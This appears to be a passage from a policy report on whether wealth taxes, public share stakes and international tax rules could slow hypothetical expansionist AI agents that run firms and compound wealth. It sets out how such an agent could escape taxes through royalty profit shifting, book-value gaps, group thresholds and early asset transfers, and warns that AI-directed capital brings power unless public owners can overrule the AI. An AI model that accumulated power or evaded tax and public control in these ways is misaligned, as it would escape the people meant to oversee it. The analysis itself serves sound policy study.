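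Suppose a firm has $1 billion of assets and 100 million shares, earns 10 percent a year and reinvests everything. To pay the tax, it issues another 100 million shares. The private owners now own only half of the firm, but the firm still has all $1 billion of its assets.

| Policy | Yearly growth | Firm's assets after 20 years | Value of the public's shares after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10% | $6.7 billion | None |
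| Tax of half the shares | 10% | $6.7 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Tax of half the shares, then a 5% yearly dividend | 5% | $2.7 billion | $1.3 billion |
| One-time cash tax of half the assets | 10%, after the initial loss | $3.4 billion | None |

In the third row, the firm pays every shareholder 5 percent of the value of their shares each year. The public fund receives half of that money, in addition to the shares in the last column. The dividend slows the firm's growth because it takes cash out of the firm.

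The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year but would not require companies to pay dividends. If they paid none, the fund could raise the money by selling shares to private investors. The firm would then keep growing by 10 percent a year, while the public's stake would fall from 50 percent to about 18 percent in 20 years. The bill prohibits payouts that require selling shares, so Congress might have to spend less instead.

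The tax also favors growth from retained profits. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. If a firm worth $1 billion sold $100 million of new shares, its existing private owners would lose about $50 million. If it reinvested $100 million of profit, it would issue no shares and owe nothing more. An expansionist agent would usually reinvest its profits anyway, so it could avoid the extra tax without changing its behavior.

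Many AI agents would escape the first charge as well. An AI that uses someone else's model to manage a share portfolio or run a shipping line is not in any business the bill covers. A company without members has no outstanding shares, so it is unclear how the 50 percent formula would apply to it.

### Using the public's votes

An independent seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The Treasury would receive shares of each class in proportion, so it would get half the votes even where founders hold special voting stock. With exactly half, the commission could block most decisions that need a shareholder majority, but it could not force a dividend without at least one other shareholder's support.

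*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, quotes him as wanting the American people to be able to slow AI down. The fund's board representatives could pursue public safety even against the company's financial interests, for example by opposing a new data center. A board that refused to approve any expansion could stop most of an AI-run firm's growth, so this power could slow the firm far more than the 5 percent payout would, especially at high returns.

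The commission would also have reasons to let the companies grow. Its official goals include financial solvency, and slowing the companies would probably shrink the fund's payments to the public, which depend on share prices. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

In the opinion piece *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) argues that the government would have an incentive to make sure AI companies never fail. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, although Congress could pay for one from other revenue. In *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) raises a similar concern about smaller stakes, because the government would be regulating companies it partly owned.

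The bill went to committee the day Sanders introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it had no official co-sponsors at the time. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. Unless it passes, it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

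### OpenAI's public wealth fund

Public ownership has supporters in the industry and the White House too. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund, among other ideas the company calls exploratory. The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. AI companies would provide part of the starting money, and the fund would invest in both AI companies and other businesses.

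President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares and Anthropic would not take part. In July, Altman was reportedly suggesting that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its shares to an American fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). If all the companies in Sanders's estimate did this, the fund would own about $700 billion in shares. An annual payout of 5 percent would give each American roughly $100.

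In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may want a public fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. A small non-voting stake would give the government little power to slow these companies and a financial reason not to slow them.

### Keeping up without slowing AI

A public fund could still prevent ownership from concentrating. In the earlier case, AI companies earn 30 percent a year and reinvest it, while people's savings grow by only 3 percent. If people owned shares in those companies through a public fund that paid out 5 percent of its value each year, the fund would grow by 25 percent a year, only 5 points slower than the holdings of a private owner who reinvests everything. If it paid out nothing, it would grow just as fast as those holdings.

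Universal basic capital gives everyone a share of capital income. Its main attraction is that people benefit from the same high returns as the agent, and nobody has to predict those returns to set a tax rate. The fund pays a great deal if AI produces a windfall and little if AI disappoints. A one-time transfer of existing shares leaves the return on a company's next investment unchanged, but founders of new companies might still invest less if they expected to lose half of their shares on reaching $200 million in receipts.

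With a public stake, the AI would still decide how to use all the assets in the companies it runs. AI-held wealth would grow as fast as before, and people would own more of it on paper. A large stake directly addresses the danger that people will become poor while AI's owners grow rich. But directing most of the world's capital also brings power, and the stake limits that danger only if the public owner can overrule the AI.

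Alaska's Permanent Fund, which the state created from oil revenue 50 years ago, shows that a public fund can pay dividends for decades, though the amount can vary a lot. Each resident received $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The fund invests around the world, and its holdings were never meant to give Alaskans control over the oil companies.

### Would the commitments hold up in court?

No court has yet had to enforce a windfall clause against a company that owed a large donation. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines whether an English court would order a company to keep its promise and when breaking the contract might be cheaper. Forced share transfers carry a different legal risk. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that American companies could challenge a government acquisition of their shares as a taking of property, for which the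 Constitution requires compensation. Sanders calls the transfer in his bill an excise tax, and judges would have to decide whether it is one.

A company that owed a full windfall donation would be among the most powerful organizations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might find loopholes, outspend its opponents in court or bribe officials. They suggest requiring the company to pay the distributors' legal fees and giving the distributors access to any AI that would help the company win a lawsuit. An AI-run company would then have to give the distributors a system as capable as the one directing its own defense, and someone would have to verify that it had done so.

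## What happened when countries taxed personal wealth?

Most rich countries that once charged a yearly tax on personal wealth have abolished it. Twelve members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had such a tax in 1990 and four had one in 2017, according to the OECD's *The Role and Design of Net Wealth Taxes in the OECD* (2018). France then replaced its tax with one on real estate alone. That left Norway, Spain and Switzerland, the three countries the Economics Observatory counted for 2020. Colombia, which joined the OECD that year, also taxes wealth.

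Governments repealed wealth taxes because they feared that capital would leave and because exemptions, avoidance and evasion had shrunk the tax base. The taxes also cost a lot to run for the revenue they raised, which in 2016 ranged from 0.2 percent of GDP in Spain to 1 percent in Switzerland. The Economics Observatory finds limited support for the claim that wealth taxes damaged economies, and attributes the repeals more to poor design and changes in political ideas.

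Revenue from wealth taxes did not keep up with wealth. In eight large economies, household wealth grew by almost 80 percent relative to national income between 1970 and 2010, yet most countries with a wealth tax collected no larger a share of GDP than before. The OECD attributes this to changes in the tax rules, outdated property values, and avoidance. The effective tax rate therefore probably fell as fortunes grew, but it would need to rise to slow compounding.

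### Saving less

People can respond to a wealth tax by saving less, moving away, hiding assets or undervaluing them. An expansionist agent would not save less, because it has almost nothing else to do with its money. Evidence about saving therefore applies to it much less than evidence about hiding assets.

The best evidence on saving comes from Denmark, which taxed wealth above roughly the 98th percentile at 2.2 percent a year, or half of a 4.4 percent return. From 1989 the government cut the rate to 1 percent and doubled the threshold for married couples, and in 1997 it abolished the tax. *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* (Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2019) uses the 1989 reform to compare similar people who faced different taxes.

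Couples between about the 98th and 99th percentiles of wealth stopped owing the tax, while single people with the same wealth still owed it. After eight years, the change had raised the couples' taxable wealth by about 19 percent. For the very rich, Jakobsen and colleagues compared people who gained from the rate cut with people whose total taxes had reached a ceiling of 78 percent of taxable income. People at the ceiling owed nothing extra on an additional krone of wealth, so the cut did not affect them. Over eight years, taxable wealth rose by 31 percent among people below the ceiling compared with those at it. In a 30-year simulation, the effects grew to 30 percent for the couples and 65 percent for the very rich.

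Only about a tenth of the increase among the couples, and a fifth among the very rich, came from keeping more of each year's return. The rest came from changes in people's behavior. Most of that change was probably extra saving, because banks and other institutions reported most assets to the tax office and few people declared wealth just below the threshold. But the data come from tax records, so Jakobsen and colleagues can't rule out that people also hid less of their wealth.

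A wealth tax may therefore slow the growth of human fortunes several times as much as the offsetting formulas imply. If an AI agent reinvested everything whatever the tax rate, the tax would slow its growth only as much as the formulas imply, unless the agent also hid assets.

The effect of Denmark's wealth tax cuts is hard to see in national figures. The richest 1 percent of Danes owned about 20 percent of all wealth in 2012, and their share had been roughly stable since the late 1990s, even without the tax. Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that growing pension savings, which are spread fairly evenly, may have masked the effect.

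### Hiding assets and undervaluing them

In Switzerland, people seem to have responded to wealth taxes mostly by hiding assets. Each canton sets its own wealth tax, people declare their own financial assets, and tax offices can see bank records only in criminal cases. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) compared cantons that changed their rates at different times and found that a cut of one percentage point raised reported wealth by about 43 percent within six years.

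The Swiss canton of Lucerne halved its wealth tax rate in 2009, while the canton of Bern narrowly decided against a large cut. Tax records show that reported wealth in Lucerne then rose sharply compared with Bern.

| Source of Lucerne's increase | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Financial assets of people who stayed | 49% |
| Wealthy people moving in | 24% |
| Higher house prices | 21% |
| Extra saving, including the tax saved | Up to 6% |

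Brülhart and colleagues think the largest part of the rise in reported wealth after tax cuts is mostly wealth that people had previously hidden. Even so, reported wealth never rose enough to make up for the revenue lost to a tax cut.

Swedes could hide much less of their wealth, because financial institutions reported most assets directly. Sweden taxed wealth above a threshold at 1.5 percent until 2007. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Seim 2017) estimated that an extra percentage point of tax lowered taxable wealth by only about 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Seim checked tax returns against records that the tax agency did not have, and found that undervalued assets explained about a third of the response. The rest also looked like evasion and avoidance, and he found no sign that people saved less. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, an unusual number of people declared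 wealth just below the threshold, but this pattern appeared only in the assets they reported themselves.

The Swiss estimate is more than a hundred times the Swedish one, and the difference in reporting explains only part of that. Seim counted people clustered just below the threshold, while Brülhart and colleagues followed total wealth for years after a reform. A count at the threshold misses people far above it, who can't get below it by declaring slightly less wealth.

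Colombia has charged higher rates. It taxed large fortunes at 1.2 percent a year from 2006 to 2009, and in 2010 it imposed a temporary levy that reached 6 percent for people with more than about $2.6 million. The levy applied to all of a person's taxable wealth once that wealth reached 1 billion pesos, about $520,000. Someone who declared exactly that amount owed 1 percent of it, while someone who declared slightly less owed nothing.

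Many people promptly declared slightly less wealth. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation* (Londoño-Vélez and Avila-Mahecha, 2024) calculates that this immediately cost the government up to a fifth of the revenue it expected. People can't rearrange real assets that quickly, so nearly all of the drop was misreporting. They understated business assets that no bank reported and exaggerated their debts. Many kept declaring low wealth for at least two years after the tax ended, apparently to avoid attention and future taxes.

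The richest Colombians also moved assets into offshore companies. Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha detected this by matching tax records with the Panama Papers, leaked files from a law firm that created such companies. Their earlier study, *Enforcing Wealth Taxes in the Developing World* (2021), estimated that two-fifths of the wealthiest 0.01 percent evaded tax and these evaders hid a third of their wealth offshore. Compliance improved when the government offered a voluntary disclosure program and the leak raised the risk of being caught.

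If the evaders were about as rich as the rest of that group, they had hidden roughly 13 percent of the group's wealth. A government can tolerate this when the tax is low. If hidden and visible wealth earn the same return, hidden wealth would take about 125 years to equal visible wealth under a 1.5 percent annual tax, but only about 12 years under a 15 percent tax. Evasion that hardly mattered under past wealth taxes could therefore defeat a tax set at the offsetting rate.

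### Moving away

Spain brought back its wealth tax in 2011 and let each region change the rates. Madrid set its rate to zero, so a person with €3 million could save up to about €9,400 a year by living there. *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination* (Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano, 2024) compared people whose wealth was just above or below the level at which the tax had applied. After six years, the tax had increased Madrid's wealthy population by about 7.5 percent and reduced that of other regions by 1.7 percent.

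Regional tax offices confirmed that some of these people had falsely reported moving, but Agrawal and colleagues can't tell how many. A person with homes in two regions could claim to live mostly in Madrid, which would shelter even their land and buildings elsewhere from the tax.

The other regions lost about 5 percent of their wealth tax revenue. They lost six times as much in income tax, because the people who left had been paying both. Madrid gained from the arrivals, but Agrawal and colleagues calculate that it would collect more in total if it agreed to charge the same positive rate as the other regions.

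People can move between regions of one country more easily than between countries. Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2025) studied emigration from Sweden and Denmark in *Taxing Top Wealth*. After Sweden repealed its wealth tax, rich people became 30 percent less likely to leave, but so few had been leaving each year that the repeal had only a modest effect on how many lived there. Raising the tax by one percentage point would reduce the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent in the long run. The results from the Danish reforms were similar.

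The 2025 study also finds that emigration, which dominates the public debate, costs the government less than half as much revenue as the other responses combined. For each extra dollar that a higher wealth tax would otherwise raise, the government loses 22 cents because people leave and 54 cents because those who stay save less, avoid the tax or evade it. This would leave about 24 cents.

### Norway after 2022

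Wealthy Norwegians responded much more sharply to a tax increase. In 2022, Norway raised its top wealth tax rate from 0.85 to 1.1 percent and also raised the tax on dividends. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol, 2025) compared households worth more than 100 million kroner, about $10 million, with households worth 15 to 25 million kroner, whose average wealth tax rate barely changed. The share of the richer group that emigrated each year rose from 0.2 percent to more than 2 percent, while the other group's rate did not change significantly.

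Those who left Norway were about twice as rich as those who stayed, and had paid about 2.3 percent of all wealth tax in 2021. By 2024, about 300 multimillionaires and billionaires had moved to Switzerland, according to The Local's *How Norway's wealth tax drove out the rich without breaking the bank* (2025). The economist Floris Zoutman told The Local that the wealth tax was only part of the cause, because dividend and capital gains taxes had risen at the same time.

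It is unclear how much revenue Norway will lose in the long run. In Blandhol's economic model, wealth tax revenue eventually falls by more than 80 percent, mostly because entrepreneurs leave. BNN Bloomberg's *Norway's lesson for Europe on wealth taxes* (2025) reports that revenue has so far risen to 0.6 percent of GDP. Blandhol's data end in 2022, and that year may have been exceptional. Working with Norwegians' *Norway's Wealth Tax, Explained* cites a finance ministry estimate that emigrants took 134 billion kroner of untaxed gains out of the country in 2022 but only 8 billion in 2023, after the government tightened its exit rules. It puts the lost wealth tax at about 0.77 billion kroner a year, compared with expected revenue of 35 billion in 2026.

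In 2021, the small municipality of Bø in northern Norway cut its residents' wealth tax rate from 0.85 to 0.35 percent. According to *Behavioral responses to wealth taxation in Norway* (2023), average taxable wealth in Bø then rose by the equivalent of 67 percent for each percentage point cut from the rate, mainly because wealthy people moved there.

### What the tax office could see

Wealth taxes worked best when someone other than the owner reported the owner's wealth. In France, a reform let people below a certain level of wealth leave most details off their tax returns. The wealth these people declared then grew half a percentage point more slowly each year (Garbinti, Goupille-Lebret and colleagues, 2023). Evasion is the likely reason, because the incomes that employers and banks reported for them did not change.

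Banks can't report the value of a private company, because its shares are rarely traded. Norway taxes such shares at their book value, which is the company's assets minus its debts, as recorded in its accounts. In 2021 this came to about 70 percent of market value on average, according to an estimate that Blandhol cites. The gap could be much larger for a company whose value lies in software and expected growth. If an AI-run firm had a book value of $100 million, all of it in equipment, and buyers would pay $1 billion for the firm, a 1.1 percent tax on book value would take only 0.11 percent of its market value. Raising the rate for everyone would not solve this, because a shipping company whose book value matched its market value would then pay far too much.

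Sweden exempted most private business wealth from its wealth tax. Anyone who owned more than a quarter of a private company owed no wealth tax on it, and shares in other unlisted companies were also exempt. These exemptions are a major reason the richest Swedes paid only about 0.5 percent on average, even though the tax rate was 1.5 percent. To stop people from sheltering personal savings in their firms, officials counted some of a firm's cash as personal wealth if its liquid assets were more than twice its short-term debts. A firm that immediately spent its profits on new machines would easily have stayed under that limit.

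Ceilings like Denmark's, which most countries with wealth taxes have had, create a further problem because they favor owners whose firms reinvest the most. Suppose a Dane with a taxable income of 10 million kroner owned a firm worth 1 billion that reinvested nearly all its profit. A 2.2 percent wealth tax would have come to about 22 million kroner, but the ceiling would have limited all of the owner's personal taxes to 7.8 million. The less the firm paid out, the lower the ceiling would have been.

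Some countries have taxed the wealth of companies. Such a tax would reach even an AI-run firm without human shareholders. Colombia had one during the years that Londoño-Vélez and Avila-Mahecha studied, and exempted the shares that people held in the taxed companies. Luxembourg abolished its wealth tax on individuals in 2006 but still taxes the wealth of companies, at 0.5 percent on the first €500 million and 0.05 percent above that, so the largest companies pay the lowest effective rate.

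### Votes in France and California

In 2025 the French parliament considered a version of Zucman's 2 percent minimum tax that would apply to people with more than €100 million. The National Assembly, the lower house, passed it in February, but the Senate rejected it in June. Supporters then tried to add it to the 2026 budget, but the Assembly voted it down on October 31, 228 to 172.

Much of the argument was about the proposal's tax on business assets. Opponents pointed to the founders of the French AI company Mistral, who owned very valuable shares but whose company made no profit, so they could not have paid the tax from their income. Zucman replied that they could pay in shares. Paying in shares would not have slowed the company's growth, and neither would Sanders's share tax.

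In November 2026, California voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. The money would mostly have replaced federal funding for health care. The union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, according to *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (Hwang, 2026). About 52 percent of voters rejected it. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from taxing people's financial assets in the future. *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (ABC News, 2026) explains that legislators can't override the ban, so only another ballot measure could lift it.

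Opponents outspent supporters by about ten to one. Their main committee raised more than $333 million, nearly a third of it from the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, and Hwang puts billionaires' total spending against the tax at $378 million. That was less than half a percent of the revenue at stake, so it was a good investment if it changed the result. But the money may not have decided the outcome. Governor Gavin Newsom and several traditional Democratic allies also opposed the tax, partly because California depends heavily on income tax from its richest residents. Voters in the same election extended a higher income tax on high earners, and Washington State's voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million.

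The evidence on departures consists mostly of individual cases. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that Google founders Brin and Larry Page started cutting ties with the state before the vote. Zuckerberg promised to stay for eight years and arranged a way with Meta to pay the tax without losing his ownership stake. Because the tax failed, nobody can measure how many others would have left if it had passed.

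Even if the tax had passed, it would hardly have slowed compounding. A fortune growing by 7.1 percent a year, the average for the world's richest households since 1987, would have recovered the 5 percent taken by the tax in about nine months. At 20 percent growth, it would have taken about three months. The union plans to try again in 2028, when it would also have to overcome Proposition 42.

### The highest rates that lasted

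Spain has the highest yearly rate of these countries. Its standard rate on wealth above about €10.7 million has been 3.5 percent since 2021, although a limit tied to income can reduce the bill by up to four-fifths. Colombia charged a higher rate, 6 percent, but only once.

The table applies these rates to the earlier example of an agent that starts with 1 percent of all wealth and has a growth advantage of 15 percentage points. In this calculation, only the agent pays the tax, it pays the full rate on everything it owns, and the government spends the revenue.

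| Tax | Top yearly rate | What lowered the effective rate | Years until the agent holds half of all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | None | | 31 |
| Norway since 2022 | 1.1% | Book values for private companies | 33 |
| Sweden until 2007 | 1.5% | Exemptions for private companies | 34 |
| Denmark until 1989 | 2.2% | Ceiling tied to income | 36 |
| Spain since 2021 | 3.5% | Limit tied to income | 40 |

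The offsetting rate in this case is 15 percent, more than four times Spain's top rate. Past rates come closer to offsetting the agents' advantage when returns are ordinary. If everyone earns 6 percent and other owners reinvest half, the offsetting rate is 3 percent. Denmark's full rate would cancel almost three-quarters of the advantage, and Spain's top rate would cancel all of it. The 0.5 percent that the richest Swedes actually paid would cancel only a sixth.

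## Can a tax follow capital across borders?

Few rich people emigrate to avoid a wealth tax, but a company can move its profits abroad without moving anyone. A company that operates in several countries has some choice over which subsidiary reports the profit, and many choose one in a tax haven, a place that taxes foreign companies lightly. An AI-run firm could do the same.

### How companies move profits

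*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, describes three ways multinational groups shift profits to tax havens. Subsidiaries in high-tax countries can sell to a sister company in a haven at low prices and buy from it at high prices. They can also borrow from it and pay it interest. Finally, the group can transfer patents, trademarks or algorithms to the haven company, which then charges the other companies royalties.

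An AI-run firm would be well placed to shift profits through royalties, because its most valuable asset may be software. Suppose it earns $100 million in a country with a 25 percent corporate tax. It would owe $25 million there, but if it pays a subsidiary in a tax haven $80 million for the right to use its own model, it owes only $5 million. Tax law requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay, but this is hard to enforce when no unrelated company has ever paid for the model.

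Gidron and colleagues estimate that multinationals shifted about $1.04 trillion in profits to tax havens in 2023. This was 34 percent of the profits they booked outside their home countries, up from 4 percent in 1975, and it cost governments about 8 percent of corporate tax revenue. Ireland received the most, at $184 billion.

The estimate comes from comparing profits with wages. Foreign companies in Ireland reported $6.67 of profit for every dollar of wages in 2023. Local firms there earned about 50 cents per dollar of wages in the first such comparison, which used 2015 data. Gidron and colleagues count the excess as shifted profit. The method would not work for firms that AI runs without employees, because their profits would be enormous relative to wages in any country.

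Profit shifting has declined slightly. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022) estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that companies shifted 36 percent of multinational profits to tax havens in 2015. The later series of estimates peaks just before the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent in 2018. American companies account for the whole decline since then, while the share of profits that other companies shift rose from 27 to 31 percent.

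Governments have also competed by lowering their rates. Statutory corporate tax rates roughly halved between 1980 and the late 2010s, and the worldwide effective rate fell from 27 percent in 1967 to 20 percent in 2023. Revenue kept pace with world income only because profits grew faster than income. Rates have been moving away from the 50 percent needed to offset the agent's advantage in the earlier example where everyone earns the same return.

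### Private fortunes and bank reports

Household wealth held offshore grew sharply in the 1980s and 1990s and has been roughly stable relative to world GDP since 2001, according to Faye, Godar and colleagues, in *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023*. Switzerland's share has fallen, while Asian financial centers, Britain and the United States have gained. The Tax Observatory's *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (2026) puts offshore wealth at around 7 percent of households' net financial wealth. The total was about $13.25 trillion in 2023, according to the charity Oxfam.

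Owning assets abroad is legal if the owner declares them, and owners now declare far more than they used to. Since 2017, banks in over 100 countries have reported foreign residents' balances and investment income to the local tax office, which sends the information to each customer's home country. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report* for 2024 credits this automatic exchange with reducing offshore tax evasion by a factor of three. Oxfam (2026) estimates that untaxed offshore wealth equaled 3.2 percent of world GDP in 2022, with a range of 1.8 to 4.4 percent. The central estimate is about a quarter of all offshore wealth.

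The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, is much less optimistic. Its *State of Tax Justice 2025 Methodology Offshore Tax Evasion* (2025) puts undeclared offshore wealth at $13.6 trillion, slightly more than Oxfam's figure for all offshore wealth. Both figures start from assets missing from countries' financial statistics, so the disagreement seems to be mainly about how much of that wealth owners have declared to tax offices.

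The system does not cover real estate, many poorer countries do not take part, and the United States has never joined. The Tax Justice Network argues that staying out helped make the United States the favorite place to hide foreign wealth.

Bank reporting rules could also miss wealth held by AI agents. When a company earns its income mainly from investments, its bank has to identify the people who control it and report them as well as the company. When a company runs an active business, the bank generally reports only the company, to the country where the company is resident. If an AI ran a manufacturer registered in a tax haven, the haven's tax office might be the only one told about the manufacturer's bank account. A bank that looked for the person behind a company with no members would find nobody, although it might then refuse to open the account.

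The OECD has designed a similar system for cryptocurrency, the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework. Exchanges and brokers report their customers' trades and transfers. Those in the EU, Britain and some other countries started collecting the data in January 2026, and tax offices are due to start exchanging it in 2027. The reports cover transactions, not balances, so they would help with a capital income tax more than with a wealth tax. Nobody reports a payment that goes directly from one private wallet to another.

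### The 15 percent minimum tax

In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed that multinationals with yearly revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits. Countries started applying the rule in 2024, and more than 60 have now done so, according to Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*.

A company calculates its effective rate separately for each country. If it earns $100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5 percent, it owes a top-up of $10 million. The haven has the first right to collect the top-up. If it does not, the parent company's home country can, and if that country does not either, other countries where the group operates can. Fair Tax Mark's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking* reports that dozens of countries quickly passed domestic top-up taxes so that they could collect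 the money first.

This order changes what a haven gains from low rates, because another country collects the tax if the haven leaves large multinationals' profits untaxed. Ireland expects the top-up to bring in €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year over the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, asks whether this means the tax is working or whether havens will now compete in other ways, such as incentives.

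The global minimum tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 percent of the world's corporate tax receipts. The OECD had expected considerably more once the rules were fully in force. *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* describes a design that compares companies just above the €750 million threshold with companies just below it. Researchers using this design found that effective tax rates rose, while investment and employment did not measurably fall. This is encouraging evidence about taxing mobile companies, but it covers only one year and a small tax increase.

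The OECD (2026) estimates that the tax will reduce profit shifting by 23 to 45 percent in the longer term. But Koch, Rehrl and Spengel, in *More Is Not Always Better*, conclude that the EU's measures against tax avoidance, including this one, have closed some channels but added little revenue relative to their complexity.

The 15 percent minimum tax applies to the profit in a firm's accounts, but it counts tax postponed through expensing as tax paid. A firm that reinvests everything in a country with a 21 percent corporate tax and full expensing could therefore pay nothing and still meet the minimum. In a country without a corporate tax, the same firm would have no tax to postpone, so it would owe the top-up.

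Even where it applies, the global minimum tax's top-up would do little to slow compounding. From 2033 the rules will exempt profit equal to 5 percent of the value of a firm's buildings and equipment. A firm with $1 billion of machines and a 10 percent return would make $100 million, of which $50 million would be exempt. It would owe 15 percent of the other $50 million, or $7.5 million. If it reinvested the rest, it would grow by 9.25 percent a year. At a 30 percent return, it would grow by 26.25 percent.

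The €750 million threshold also applies to corporate groups, which accountants define mainly by who controls each company through shares or contracts. An AI that ran many companies with no common owner might keep each below the threshold.

### The exemption for American companies

On January 5, 2026, the 147 countries and territories in the OECD's tax negotiations agreed on a "side by side" arrangement with the United States. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* presents the arrangement as preserving the gains made so far. According to Milin and Georges in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, American multinationals still owe any domestic top-up tax in the countries where they earn profits, but if a haven does not charge one, other countries can no longer collect the top-up from the American group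 instead.

The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, at 12.6 to 14 percent, and applies it to a company's combined foreign income. Suppose a company earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in one and nothing in the other. A 15 percent minimum adds $15 of tax if it applies to each country separately, but only $10 if it applies to the combined $200, because the extra $5 paid in the first country counts toward the minimum in the second.

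Countries will review the exemption by 2029, and the United States could lose it if it cuts its corporate rate below 20 percent or weakens its minimum taxes. For now, the exemption matters a great deal for AI because most of the leading AI companies are American. Many of the rest are Chinese, and Retail Banker International reports that China and India have not followed through on their commitments to the minimum tax either.

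### The United Nations talks

UN members are negotiating a broader tax treaty, the Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation. Its terms of reference include taxing very rich people effectively. Countries are also working on a separate protocol on income from cross-border services in a digital economy, which could cover AI services sold from abroad. The Tax Justice Network's *The State of Tax Justice 2026* (2026) reports that countries are due to agree on a final text in about July 2027.

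In August 2026, some countries supported requiring members of the UN tax convention to renegotiate existing tax treaties to match it, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. That would matter because many of those treaties cap the withholding taxes a country can charge on royalties and license fees. But the United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, and Tax Justice Network accuses the EU and Britain of resisting too in *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026). If the main AI-producing countries did not sign, the convention would mostly help countries that buy AI services to tax those services where they are used.

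### What one country can do alone

An exit tax discourages owners from leaving. It typically treats a person or company that moves abroad as having sold everything on the day of departure, and taxes the gain. EU countries have to charge one when companies move assets or their tax residence out of the country. An AI-run firm could keep the bill small by moving assets before they gain much value. If it transfers a new model to a tax haven while the model is worth $10 million, the exit tax applies to at most that amount, even if the model is later worth $10 billion.

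Senator Warren's wealth tax plan included a much heavier version, which would have taken 40 percent of wealth above $50 million from Americans who gave up their citizenship. Suppose an owner can pay an exit tax at rate x on everything and then escape a yearly wealth tax at rate w, while earning the same return abroad. Leaving makes the owner richer after

ln(1/(1 − x))/w years

With a 40 percent exit tax, leaving becomes profitable after 17 years if the wealth tax is 3 percent, and after about 3.4 years if it is 15 percent. Even an 80 percent exit tax would make leaving unprofitable for only 11 years under a 15 percent wealth tax. A person in their seventies might not think that worth the wait, but an agent that never dies would. Exit taxes are therefore least effective against AI agents facing high wealth taxes.

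Taxing by citizenship makes it harder to escape a tax by moving abroad. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and treats a company as American if its founders registered it in the US, even if its managers are abroad. Other rules stop most American companies from escaping US tax by putting themselves under a foreign parent company. But an AI has no citizenship, and it could register its next company in another country and direct all new investment there.

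Citizenship taxation also requires information from foreign banks. Trammell and Patel cite the 2010 Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, which put a 30 percent tax on payments from the United States to banks that did not report their American customers. They credit the act with ending Swiss banking secrecy. The law worked because hardly any bank could do without American payments.

A country can instead tax foreign companies on what they sell to its residents. Britain introduced a 2 percent tax in 2020 on the British revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. If the earlier example firm, with $1 billion of capital and $500 million of revenue, paid 2 percent on all its sales and could not raise its prices, its growth would fall from 10 percent to 9 percent. To cancel a 5-point growth advantage, every country where the firm sold would have to charge 10 percent.

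Taxing sales also addresses an objection to token taxes. Wossnig cites the writer Dave Friedman's argument that a tax on domestic AI providers in effect subsidizes foreign ones. If the tax depends on where the customer is, a provider can't avoid it by moving its servers abroad.

The obstacle to these levies is mostly political. Canada dropped a 3 percent digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Even so, in October 2026 the OECD's members and partners asked it for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

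Gidron and colleagues mention a more thorough reform, formulary apportionment. Countries would add up a company's worldwide profit and divide it among themselves using a formula, for example in proportion to sales. If a company made 30 percent of its sales in France, France would tax 30 percent of its profit, wherever the company had booked it. Most American states already divide companies' profits this way. The reform would work better if many countries used the same formula, and it would miss a firm that sold only to other firms in tax havens.

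### Why automation could make capital more mobile

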